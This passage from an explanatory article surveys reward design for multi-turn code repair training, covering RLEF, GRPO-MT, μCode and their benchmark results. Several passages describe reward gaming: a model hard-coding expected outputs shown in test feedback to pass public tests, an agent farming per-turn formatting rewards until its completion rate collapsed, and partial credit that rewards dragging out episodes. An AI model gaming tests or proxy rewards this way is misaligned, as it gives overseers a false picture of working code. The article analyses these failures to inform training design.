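# Rewarding each attempt in multi-turn code repair training

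## How models are trained to repair code over several attempts

Multi-turn code repair training teaches a language model to write a program, read its test results, and write a corrected program. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a number (the reward) for how well it went, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The training problems usually come from competitive programming and are short and self-contained, each with a precise statement and a set of tests. If the model makes only one attempt per problem, the reward clearly belongs to that program, but several attempts produce several programs, many of them wrong, and researchers disagree about how much reward the wrong ones should get.

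Before anyone trained models on repair loops, developers pasted error messages back into the prompt and asked again. Ekbote and colleagues (2025) note in *MURPHY* that this improves the answers but leaves the model itself unchanged. The improvement can also be smaller than it looks, because a model that gets three tries would solve more problems even without feedback. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on CodeContests, a collection of hard competition problems. It solved 25.3% of the test problems when it wrote three programs independently, and 24.3% when it wrote up to three in sequence with feedback after each failure. The hope is that a trained model can solve more problems with the same three attempts.

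### The repair loop

In RLEF, the model receives a problem statement and writes a complete program, which the training system runs on a small set of public tests. If any test fails, the system adds a message called execution feedback to the conversation. It lists each failing input with the wrong and expected outputs, an error trace, or a notice that the program ran out of time or memory. The model then writes another complete program, with the problem, its earlier programs and all the feedback in its prompt. This repeats until a program passes every public test or the model reaches the turn limit, which is three in RLEF. The system then runs the last program on a set of private tests, whose results never enter the prompt, and counts it as correct only if it passes those too. A turn, or attempt, is one program together with its test results, and an episode is the whole sequence of turns on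 one problem.

Gehring and colleagues print an example episode from their trained 70-billion-parameter model. The task is to find, for two given integers *l* and *r*, the largest remainder *a* mod *b* over all pairs with *r* ≥ *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *l*. When *l* was small enough, the first program printed half of *r*, rounded down, which is right for odd *r* but one too high for even *r*. For *l* = 8 and *r* = 26 it printed 13 instead of 12, and the feedback showed both numbers. The second program tried every *b* from *l* to *r*. This gives correct answers but would have taken about two minutes for a test line with *r* close to a billion, and the feedback reported that execution took too long. The third program computed the best *b* directly (half of *r*, rounded down, plus one, or *l* if *l* is larger) and passed both the public and the private tests.

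The feedback in that episode included the expected output, which is the main reason for keeping the public and private tests separate. Once the prompt shows that the expected output for "8 26" is 12, a later program can check for that input and print 12 without solving the problem. Training would reinforce this shortcut if the reward depended only on the public tests, but a hard-coded answer doesn't help a program pass a private test. Gehring and colleagues also note that running a handful of public tests after each attempt is faster than running a full test suite. In CodeContests, validation and test problems have between one and seven public tests, with a median of one, so passing the public tests often means passing a single test.

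Other groups vary the loop, which matters when comparing their results. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns only one failing public test per turn, to resemble real programming contests. It also lets the model continue after the public tests pass, prompting it to re-examine the program for cases the hidden tests might cover. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop with a single test suite per problem. Every program runs against the whole suite, and the episode ends when a program passes every test.

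In all these setups, every turn produces a whole candidate solution to the same problem. Wang and colleagues contrast this with software-engineering agents, which plan, call tools and interact with a larger environment. A test suite can grade every turn in the repair loop, whereas there is usually no test for a single agent action such as opening a file. Researchers training repair models can therefore choose where to assign the reward.

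### The loop as a decision process

Reinforcement learning needs the loop in the form of a Markov decision process: a series of states, an action in each state, and a reward for the action. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, give a clean version. Let $x$ be the problem, $y_t$ the program at turn $t$, and $o_t$ the feedback on it. The state at turn $t$ is everything so far,

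$$s_t = (x, y_1, o_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

so that $s_1$ is just the problem. The action is the whole program $y_t$. The model, with parameters $\theta$, acts as the policy $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, which is the probability that it writes this program in this state. (Strictly speaking the process is only partially observable, as Gehring and colleagues point out, because the private tests affect the reward and the model has no access to them.)

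Each turn has a reward $r_t$, which may be zero. The return from turn $t$ is the reward still to come, counting the current turn:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T.$$

Here $T$ is the last turn and $\gamma$, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct program at turn three. The return from the first turn is 1 with $\gamma = 1$, the value RLEF uses, and 0.81 with $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0$ it is 0, because each turn's return includes only its own reward. Much of the disagreement over how to reward attempts is about what to use as $r_t$ and how much later rewards should count toward earlier turns.

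A language model writes a program one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. An "action" can therefore be a single token, or it can be a whole turn, which here is one complete program. Zhang (2026) distinguishes the two in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models. The survey's token-level description suits a model that writes one long answer, and its turn-level description suits a model that exchanges messages with an environment. In the repair loop, whole programs receive the reward, though each training update still adjusts the probabilities of tokens.

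### From reward to update

The methods in this field are nearly all policy-gradient methods. They let the model produce episodes, and then shift its parameters so that some of the programs it wrote become more probable and others less. Write $\tau$ for an episode and $R(\tau)$ for its total reward. The direction that raises the expected total reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

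The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes program $y_t$ more likely, and the reward scales it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the derivation. The probability of an episode is the product of the model's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment here is a test runner, which does not depend on $\theta$, so its terms drop out of the gradient and only the model's terms remain.

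The formula weights every turn by the total reward, including reward that arrived before that turn. A program cannot affect the results of earlier programs, so replacing $R(\tau)$ with the return $G_t$ does not change the expected update. But when all the reward comes at the end and $\gamma = 1$, $G_t$ equals $R(\tau)$ at every turn, so a useless first attempt still gets the same weight as the program that solved the problem.

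The raw return is also a noisy signal. If rewards are 0 or 1, every program in a successful episode gets a push upwards, whether the problem was trivial or nearly impossible. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the model would have earned anyway. This is safe as long as the baseline depends only on the state and not on the chosen program: the probabilities of all possible programs sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and the baseline contributes nothing on average. What remains after the subtraction is an estimate of the advantage:

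$$A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t).$$

$V(s_t)$ is the expected return from state $s_t$, and $Q(s_t, y_t)$ is the expected return if the model writes program $y_t$ in that state. Suppose correct programs earn 1 and others 0. In a state from which the model succeeds 70% of the time, a success has an estimated advantage of 0.3 and a failure has −0.7. In a state from which it succeeds 10% of the time, a success has an estimated advantage of 0.9, so training reinforces it three times as strongly.

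### PPO and GRPO

Nobody knows $V$ exactly, and the two algorithms that dominate this literature differ mainly in how they estimate it.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trains a second network, the value function $V_\psi$, to predict the return from any state. In its simplest form the advantage estimate is then $\hat{A}_t = G_t - V_\psi(s_t)$. (Implementations usually blend this with shorter-range estimates.) PPO also limits how far one batch of data can move the model. It maximizes

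$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the model that produced the batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action stops receiving any push once it has become 20% more likely than it was, and a bad one once it has become 20% less likely. The limit is no mere detail. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with this clipping. Without clipping or any other restraint the score was −0.39, where 0 stands for a random policy.

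For language models the value function is a burden. It is typically another model of about the same size as the one in training, and it must learn to predict, from half-finished text, a reward that arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to get rid of it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

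$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ gets this same advantage. The rest of the method is close to PPO, with the same clipping and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. If one program in a group of four is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct program gets an advantage of roughly 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Wang and colleagues consider this a central weakness of all-or-nothing rewards. They also don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to problems on which nearly every answer passes or nearly every answer fails.

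GRPO suits single answers better than repair episodes. Its baseline makes sense because the answers in a group respond to the same prompt. First attempts at a problem share a prompt, but each second attempt follows a different failed program and error message, and some of those starting points are better than others. A PPO value function can in principle estimate the value of any state, so it offers a way to account for these differences, though an imperfect one. Anyone who extends GRPO to several turns has to decide which programs to compare with each other, and that decision involves assumptions about how much credit each attempt deserves.

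### Which first attempt should training favour?

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each action contributed to a result. Zhang gives the standard complaint about a single reward at the end, which is that one wrong step early in a failed episode receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it. Research on mathematical reasoning makes a related distinction between outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result, and process supervision, which gives feedback on each intermediate step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on written solutions to mathematics problems. There is disagreement about how these terms apply to a series of complete programs.

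In a hypothetical example, a problem has ten tests that count towards the reward, and the model gets at most two turns. It writes two first attempts, A and B. Neither passes every test, so the system returns feedback on each, and the model writes two repairs of A and two of B.

| First attempt | Tests it passes | Tests its two repairs pass |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 10 | 10 and 5 |
| B | 6 of 10 | 6 and 6 |

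B is the better program as it stands, but one repair of A solves the problem, while neither repair of B passes more tests than B did. A may have failed in a way that exposed the bug, while B may use an approach that handles six cases and cannot handle the other four. The difference may also be luck, since two repairs of each program are a tiny sample. The model may even have discarded A and written the successful program from the problem statement, in which case it is hard to see why A should get any credit. Should training make the model more likely to write programs like A or programs like B?

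Published methods reward attempts in three main ways. The first scores only the final result and gives that score to every turn that led to it. The second rewards each attempt by its own test results, and Jain and colleagues argue that code generation needs nothing more elaborate, since a correct program can always be written in the next turn. Ekbote and colleagues take the third approach, crediting an attempt for what follows it, so that a failed program can earn reward from its successful repairs.

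RLEF gives its main reward once, at the end of the episode, although people often cite it as an example of turn-level reward. The reward is +1 if the final program passes all the tests and −1 if it fails any. Apart from a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the only penalty on an individual turn is 0.2 for a response that contains no valid code. A first attempt that passes nine tests out of ten gets the same immediate reward, zero, as one that passes none.

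## Rewarding only the finished episode

The argument for ignoring the nine passes is that the user gets only the last program, so an earlier attempt matters through its effect on that program. Any reward for the attempt itself is a stand-in for that effect, and a model can learn to earn the reward without improving the last program. Ignoring the passes still looks wasteful, because the test runner has already counted them.

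The remainder problem from RLEF's example episode shows how this could happen. A program that loops over every *b* is right on small inputs but too slow on large ones. If nine tests out of ten use small inputs, a reward for passed tests makes the slow loop more likely, even though the solution needs a different idea rather than a small edit to the loop. Summing such rewards over an episode can make the problem worse. Suppose each turn earns the share of tests it passes, with no discount. Three programs that each pass nine tests out of ten earn 2.7 in total, while a correct first program earns 1 and ends the episode.

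In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed, they think, for this kind of reason. Their agent fixes bugs in real software projects by running commands and editing files over many turns. A patch that passed the tests earned 10, a failing patch 0, an empty patch −1, and an episode without a submission −2. Each turn could also earn small rewards, such as 0.1 for a correctly formatted response, so twenty correctly formatted turns could cancel the penalty for never submitting anything. When all the rewards were added together, the completion rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, fell from 47.6% to 1.4% within 100 training steps. When the per-turn rewards counted only in episodes with a good enough final result, the completion rate rose as high as 93.8%. But formatting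 is a much cruder signal than test results, and the agent never fixed more than 0.2% of the bugs under either scheme. The experiment therefore shows that a proxy reward can wreck an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show which reward produces more correct code.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that partial credit and step-level rewards are imperfect proxies for success, so training on them pulls the model towards the proxy, whereas a reward for full correctness gives the model no proxy to drift towards. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which the model operates everyday apps by writing and running Python over dozens of turns. The reward was 1 if the result passed every hidden test and 0 otherwise. The trained model completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks and 67.6% of a harder set, and topped the public leaderboard in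 February 2026. These results are good evidence that a final reward can be enough, even for episodes much longer than three attempts at one program.

Developers of software agents often reward only the finished episode. *SWE-Master* (2026) gives 1 for a patch that passes all the relevant tests and 0 for any other, and *Li²SAO* (2026) also trains its coding agents on a binary test outcome. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the single success signal at the end of a long episode as a fundamental challenge. It adds that such a reward encourages an agent to submit a patch even when the patch is unlikely to work.

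Intermediate rewards sometimes help. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares reward schemes in a text adventure game, starting from a model that scores 0.29. Training with PPO raised the score to 0.41 when only finishing the game earned a reward, left it at 0.29 with a reward about every three steps, and raised it to 0.58 with a reward at almost every step. With RLOO, an algorithm that compares sampled episodes with one another as GRPO does, the scores for the same three schemes were 0.35, 0.55 and 0.55. The effect depends on the algorithm, and probably also on how closely the intermediate rewards track real progress.

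### How RLEF turns one result into an update

RLEF combines the final result with the two penalties mentioned earlier. In the notation of the decision process above, the reward at turn $t$ is

$$R_t = r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{last turn, all tests pass} \\ -1 & \text{last turn, any test fails} \\ -0.2 & \text{earlier turn, no valid code} \\ 0 & \text{any other earlier turn.} \end{cases}$$

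The subtracted term, known as the KL penalty, penalises drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is 0.05. Gehring and colleagues compute the probability of a program as the geometric mean of its token probabilities rather than the usual product. Suppose the trained and starting models differ by 0.1 per token in log-probability over a program of 400 tokens. The penalty would be 0.05 × 40 = 2 with the product, twice the reward for solving the problem, but 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 with the geometric mean. The product would therefore favour short responses, especially in the earlier turns, where no large reward offsets the penalty.

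The −0.2 penalty discourages invalid code in turns before the last, which the model sometimes wrote in early experiments. A purely final reward allows this, since an episode with an empty first attempt and a correct second one earns the full reward. The penalty is small enough that successes still score above failures. A success after two invalid attempts earns 0.6, while a failure with valid code throughout earns −1.

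RLEF then turns these rewards into advantages with PPO's simplest estimate, the undiscounted return minus the value network's prediction. The value network makes one prediction per turn, before the model writes the next program, so every token of that program receives the same advantage. The policy update still works token by token. Gehring and colleagues found that this mixture worked better than treating both the policy and the value function at the token level, or both at the turn level.

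A single final reward can give different turns different credit because the prediction changes from turn to turn. Suppose the model solves a problem in 30% of its episodes. Ignoring the small penalties, the expected return at the start is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Its first program fails, but the feedback points to an obvious bug, and from there the model would succeed 60% of the time. The expected return is now 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the second program passes, the first turn has an advantage of 1.4 and the second 0.8. If it fails, the advantages are −0.6 and −1.2. The more likely success was before the repair, the less training reinforces the repair for passing and the more it penalizes it for failing.

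### Results on CodeContests

Gehring and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on about 12,700 CodeContests problems and tested them on 165 others. With up to three attempts per problem, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model improved from solving 10.5% of the test problems to 16.0%, and the 70-billion-parameter model from 27.5% to 40.1%, a gain of about 21 problems. (Their text twice gives 38.0% for the larger model, but their tables give 40.1%.) The best earlier result they list is 29%, from AlphaCodium, a hand-built sequence of prompts for GPT-4 that drew 100 samples per problem and submitted five. Some of the improvement carried over to easier benchmarks with differently formatted feedback, such as HumanEval+, where the larger model rose from 75.0% to 80.4%.

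The gain from training shrinks when the model is allowed more attempts. When the 70-billion-parameter model could make 100 attempts and submit ten programs, it solved 50.3% of the test problems before training and 54.5% after. Gehring and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made the model's programs less varied, which does little harm with three attempts but more with a hundred.

These are 2024 results, published at the ICML conference in 2025, and the models are old. By October 2025 there was *CWM* (2025), an open 32-billion-parameter code model whose training already included reinforcement learning on multi-turn software engineering. The scores themselves therefore matter less now than the comparisons between ways of training the same model:

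| Training (Llama 3.1, up to three attempts) | 8B, test set | 70B, test set |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.5% | 27.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on successful episodes | 10.0% | 27.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 10.9% | 32.9% |
| Single-attempt model plus a separate repair model | 12.6% | not reported |
| RLEF with a token-level value function | 13.7% | not reported |
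| RLEF | 16.0% | 40.1% |

To collect examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them, Gehring and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter model attempt every training problem 100 times. They kept the 313,639 episodes that ended in a correct program and trained both models to reproduce the last program in each. Neither model improved on the test set, which is striking for the smaller one because its examples came from a much stronger model. The models evidently learned less here from imitating successes than from reinforcement learning on their own successes and failures.

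Reinforcement learning on single attempts uses the same training loop but ends each episode after one program. When tested with three attempts and feedback, the larger model trained this way improved by 5.4 points, a little under half of what it gained from RLEF. So a good part of the larger model's RLEF gain comes from practice at competition problems, and the rest depends on training over several turns. Nearly all of the smaller model's gain depends on training over several turns.

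Gehring and colleagues tested whether one model could write programs and a separate model could repair them. During the single-attempt run, the 8-billion-parameter model produced 1.48 million programs that failed their public tests. The researchers paired each with a randomly chosen correct program for the same problem, and trained a second model to write the correct program after seeing the failed one. Together, the two models solved 12.6% of the test problems, while the single RLEF model solved 16.0%. One likely reason is that a random correct program often has little in common with the failed one, so the pairs are poor examples of repair. Another may be that only RLEF takes later turns into account when training first attempts.

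These comparisons show that a final reward can teach a model to do better over several attempts, and that several alternatives without multi-turn reinforcement learning do worse. Gehring and colleagues did not train a model with a reward for each attempt, so the comparisons don't show whether a final reward works better than that.

### One value per turn or one per token

The token-level value function in the table leaves the reward unchanged, but the value network makes a new prediction before every token, so each token gets its own advantage. With this method, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 13.7% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% with one prediction per turn, even though token-level advantages are in principle more precise and could identify the line where a program goes wrong.

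Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Turn-PPO*. Each step within a program adds one token, but the step between programs adds a whole block of feedback that the model did not write. A value network handling both kinds of step tends towards an average that fits neither well. In their experiments on an online-shopping simulation and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, turn-level values did better than token-level ones in every setting. The difference was small in shopping (0.75 against 0.73 with one of the models) and larger in Sokoban (3.74 against 2.90 with the largest model).

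Later results are more mixed. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with turn-level values solved 78% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 35% for token-level values, but that token-level values did slightly better in the shopping task with a small model. The best method overall combined the two, using the turn-level advantage to set the average credit for a whole response and token-level differences to adjust the credit within it. None of these tasks is code repair, so RLEF's comparison is still the most relevant, although it covers only one small model.

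### GRPO-MT: the same advantage for every turn

Reproducing RLEF takes a lot of compute. A training run took about 20 hours, using 288 Nvidia H100 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2,304 for the 70-billion-parameter model. More than half of the GPUs generated programs, and the rest updated the networks. Part of the compute goes to the value network.

GRPO-MT is GRPO extended to several turns, and it has no value network. *MURPHY* uses it as a baseline. For each problem, the model writes 72 first attempts. Those that pass are finished, and each of the others receives feedback and gets a second attempt. Every episode now has one final reward. GRPO-MT computes the advantage from these rewards as GRPO does, and gives it to every token the model wrote, in both turns. The feedback text is in the prompt but does not count towards the update. (The similarly named MT-GRPO, from the work behind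 *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), is a different method with rewards for individual turns.)

We can illustrate this by treating the example of programs A and B as four episodes, two starting with each program, with RLEF's final rewards. One repair of A passes everything and the other three repairs fail, so the returns are +1, −1, −1 and −1, and their average is −0.5. The table leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which rescales all the GRPO-MT numbers equally. The last two columns give the advantages under RLEF's formula, assuming the value network has learned the exact average returns of these four episodes, which are −0.5 at the start, 0 after A (one success, one failure) and −1 after B.

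| Episode | Return | GRPO-MT, both turns | RLEF, first turn | RLEF, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then 10 of 10 | +1 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| A, then 5 of 10 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| B, then 6 of 10 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B, then 6 of 10 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A's advantages average +0.5 and B's average −0.5. Training on the final result alone therefore makes programs like A more likely and programs like B less likely, even though B passes more tests. It does this without requiring a judgement about which failure was more informative. The best feature of episode-level reward is that, on average, a first attempt's credit equals how much more often than usual success follows it.

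*MURPHY* objects that GRPO-MT cannot distinguish useful failures from useless ones when their episodes end the same way. In the last three rows, for example, A and B both receive −0.5, although A exposed something that could lead to a solution and B apparently did not. GRPO-MT can also reward a failure that did not help. If the model ignored A and wrote the successful program from scratch, A still gets +1.5.

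Both points are correct about single episodes. The errors would average out over enough episodes, but training never includes enough for that. In GRPO-MT each failed first attempt gets one repair, so A would normally appear once. Half the time that repair would be the good one and A would get its credit, but otherwise A and B would both end in failure and look identical. The objection is therefore about noise, and how much it matters depends on how many episodes training can run.

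RLEF's value function removes only some of this noise. In the table it changes only the second turn, where B's repairs are no longer penalized for failing when they had no chance of succeeding. The first-turn numbers are the same as GRPO-MT's because RLEF compares the final result with the value predicted at the start and does not use the higher value predicted after A. Li and colleagues do use it. In the simplest version of their method, with no discount, the advantage of any turn before the last is the next turn's predicted value minus the current one. A then gets 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5 in both of its episodes and B gets −0.5 in both, so A earns credit even when its repair fails. But a wrong prediction then produces wrong credit, whereas in RLEF it would only add noise.

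Some evidence suggests that the missing value function matters. When Li and colleagues trained with the same advantage for every turn, three of their five runs collapsed, while all five runs using PPO with a value function finished. They attribute the collapses to the uniform advantage and to noisy estimates from sampled groups. Their experiments don't separate these causes, since switching to PPO changes both.

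Pu and colleagues also give every turn the same advantage, and their training on much longer episodes succeeded. They blame many failures of final-reward training on groups that are too small. If each episode succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ contains both successes and failures, and so teaches the model anything, is

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

For a hard problem with $p = 0.05$, a group of 8 episodes contains a success 34% of the time, and a group of 32 does 81% of the time. A researcher using groups of 8 would see about two thirds of these problems contribute nothing and may conclude that they need partial credit, but more episodes would also help. By the same formula, the 72 episodes per problem in *MURPHY*'s GRPO-MT runs would contain a success more than 97% of the time. However, larger groups don't identify which turn deserved the credit, and they take more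 computing time on every problem.

Dropping the value network may also save less computation than it seems. In the *VETTA* experiments, Chen and colleagues cut the value network from 28 layers to two. This reduced its computing time by about 90%, and the trained agents did better than with the full network. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to a value network for a different reason. It trains on one episode per task, so it has no group to average over and relies on a good value model to keep the noise down.

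The direct comparison is missing for code repair. *MURPHY* leaves RLEF out of its experiments because of the compute RLEF requires. *MURPHY*'s own runs used eight H100s and mostly 1,000 training problems, so the difference in compute comes largely from the size of RLEF's runs. Comparing a small RLEF run with GRPO-MT on the same model would be feasible.

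## Rewarding each attempt by its own test results

A test runner can grade every program in the repair loop as soon as the model writes it, so training does not have to wait until the episode ends and then work out which turn deserved credit. Jain and colleagues build their method, μCode, on this fact. They argue that a failed attempt does no lasting damage, unlike losing a queen in chess. A model that has written two bad programs can still write a correct one on the third turn, because the tests check only the new program. The best choice at any turn is then the program most likely to be correct, and training can treat each turn as a separate problem.

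This means setting $\gamma$ to 0 in the return defined earlier. The training signal becomes less noisy because a program's reward no longer depends on what the model writes afterwards. The model also gains nothing by drawing out an episode to collect partial credit. But a first attempt gets no credit for the repairs it makes possible. How much that matters depends on how much which failed program the model writes affects its later chances of success.

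### One-step recoverability

Jain and colleagues argue that it should not matter, because code generation has a property they call one-step recoverability: a correct program can be written in the next turn whatever has gone before. Their formal definition uses the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the one with the highest possible expected return, and its value functions $Q^*$ and $V^*$. A decision process is one-step recoverable if, for every state and action,

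$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s) \le 1.$$

To show that code generation qualifies, they start from the fact that the problem $x$ alone determines whether a program is correct. They therefore set $Q^*(s_t, y_t)$ equal to the immediate reward $R(x, y_t)$, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for any other. $V^*(s_t)$ is the reward of the best available program, so

$$A^*(s_t, y_t) = R(x, y_t) - \max_{y'} R(x, y') \le 1.$$

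Chen et al.'s COBALT paper uses this derivation but restates the bound as $-1 \le A^* \le 0$, which it interprets as a limit on how much a poor action can harm later steps.

The original bound holds in every decision process because $V^*$ is the value of the best action, which makes the optimal advantage at most 0. Only the lower bound could exclude anything, and it also holds automatically in any task whose total reward lies between 0 and 1. In these tasks $Q^*$ is at least 0 and $V^*$ is at most 1, so $Q^* - V^*$ is at least −1. Chess with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise satisfies the definition, although one bad move can turn a winning position into a losing one. The bound holds in such tasks because of the scale of the rewards, whether or not a player can undo a mistake.

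The lower bound is stricter when rewards add up over turns, as they do in COBALT's objective. An episode of $T$ turns can then earn up to $T$, so a mistake with lasting effects could lose several turns' reward, and the bound rules this out. The derivation also works better with summed rewards, because an optimal policy earns the full reward on every later turn regardless of the current program. The later rewards therefore appear in both $Q^*$ and $V^*$ and cancel.

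In μCode the first correct program ends the episode, but setting $Q^*$ equal to the immediate reward leaves out the turns that follow a wrong one. The optimal policy would write a correct program on the next turn, so a wrong first program has a value of $\gamma$, not 0, and an advantage of $\gamma - 1$, not −1. The bound still holds after this correction, and choosing the program with the highest immediate reward is still optimal. But with no discount, right and wrong first programs both have an advantage of 0, so the advantage cannot be the reason for rewarding them differently.

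μCode's loop does allow one irreversible mistake. It stops as soon as a program passes the public tests, and the two benchmarks discussed below have a single public test per problem. A program that passes this test but fails a private one ends the episode with no reward and no next turn. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the model continue after the public tests pass.

### The optimal policy does not need feedback

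A larger difficulty is that the argument concerns an optimal policy, which would not need a repair loop. Jain and colleagues note that this policy depends only on the problem, not the history. It would solve every solvable problem on its first attempt. The loop exists because actual models cannot do this and may need the feedback to find the correct program.

For an actual model $\pi$, the value of a failed program with turns remaining is

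$$Q^\pi(s_t, y_t) = \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}),$$

where $V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ is what the model can expect to earn after reading this program and its feedback. Under the optimal policy this value is the same after every failure, so it drops out when we compare failed programs. Under an actual model it may vary a lot. A wrong output on a small input can reveal a bug, while a timeout may reveal only that the whole approach is too slow. Policy-gradient training updates the actual model, so the variation in $V^\pi$ is what counts, and the properties of $\pi^*$ tell us nothing about its size.

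One-step training could still be a good approximation if the variation is small, or if estimating it from a few repairs adds more noise than information. Such an empirical defence of the method seems stronger than the theoretical one.

The argument also assumes that the problem statement determines which programs are correct. Competition problems are usually precise enough for this. But if a statement doesn't specify, say, the order in which to print results, the expected output in the feedback supplies the missing information, and even the best possible policy would use it.

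### μCode trains on the best program found

μCode applies the one-step idea through imitation, without policy gradients. It trains a generator, which writes programs, and a verifier, which scores them, both initialized from the same Llama model. In each round the generator attempts the training problems in the repair loop, with up to three turns, and the tests label each program correct or incorrect. The new programs join those from earlier rounds.

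The verifier then learns to score programs from these labels. Its input is only the problem and one program, without the history. Jain and colleagues tried two training losses and got better results from the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(R_\phi(x, y^+) - R_\phi(x, y^-)\right)\right],$$

where $y^+$ is a correct program, $y^-$ is an incorrect program for the same problem, and $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the verifier scores the correct program further above the incorrect one. An accurate ranking is enough, because the next step only needs the top program.

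The verifier selects the highest-scoring program $y^*$ from all those the generator has written for each problem, on any turn. μCode then replaces the program written in each recorded state for that problem with $y^*$, a step called relabelling, and trains the generator to reproduce $y^*$ in those states. Jain and colleagues run two rounds, each starting from the original model.

Every history for a given problem therefore has the same target. The generator learns to write $y^*$ after an index error, after a wrong output and before it has attempted anything. This matches the theory, in which the best program does not depend on the history, but it also means the generator could fit the training data perfectly without using the feedback.

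### What μCode's guarantee covers

Jain and colleagues prove that after $N$ rounds at least one of the generators satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le O\left(T(\epsilon + \delta_N)\right).$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, and $\epsilon$ is the imitation error that remains even in the best generator the network can represent. The average regret $\delta_N$ is the additional error from not having found that generator yet. The proof writes the gap in return as the sum, over turns, of the generator's losses from departing from the expert. If no single departure lowers the return by more than 1, the sum grows in proportion to $T$. In tasks where an early error can spoil every remaining turn, the corresponding bound grows with $T^2$.

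The proof uses recoverability only to limit the size of $A^*$ to 1, and any task with a total reward between 0 and 1 satisfies that limit. The better bound is therefore not specific to code generation.

The guarantee is also weak for a real generator. The imitation error is the sum, over all possible programs, of the absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities. If the expert always writes one particular program and the generator writes it with probability $p$, the error is $2(1 - p)$. Over three turns, the bound is then $6(1 - p)$. The largest possible gap is 1, so the bound is informative only when $p$ exceeds five sixths. The error is the same whether or not the generator's other programs are correct. The theorem also compares the generator with an ideal expert, whereas μCode's expert can choose only among programs the generator has already written.

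### μCode's results

Jain and colleagues trained on the 374 training problems of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They tested on 500 other MBPP problems and on HumanEval's 164 problems. The main baseline trains the model to imitate its own successful multi-turn episodes. In the "best of 5" columns, the generator writes five candidates on every turn, and the public test and a verifier determine which one continues the episode.

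| Training, up to three turns | MBPP | HumanEval | MBPP, best of 5 | HumanEval, best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, no further training | 38.9% | 29.3% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| 1B, imitating successful episodes | 36.7% | 33.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| 1B, μCode | 37.9% | 35.4% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| 8B, no further training | 58.9% | 60.4% | 68.1% | 61.2% |
| 8B, imitating successful episodes | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.6% | 63.2% |
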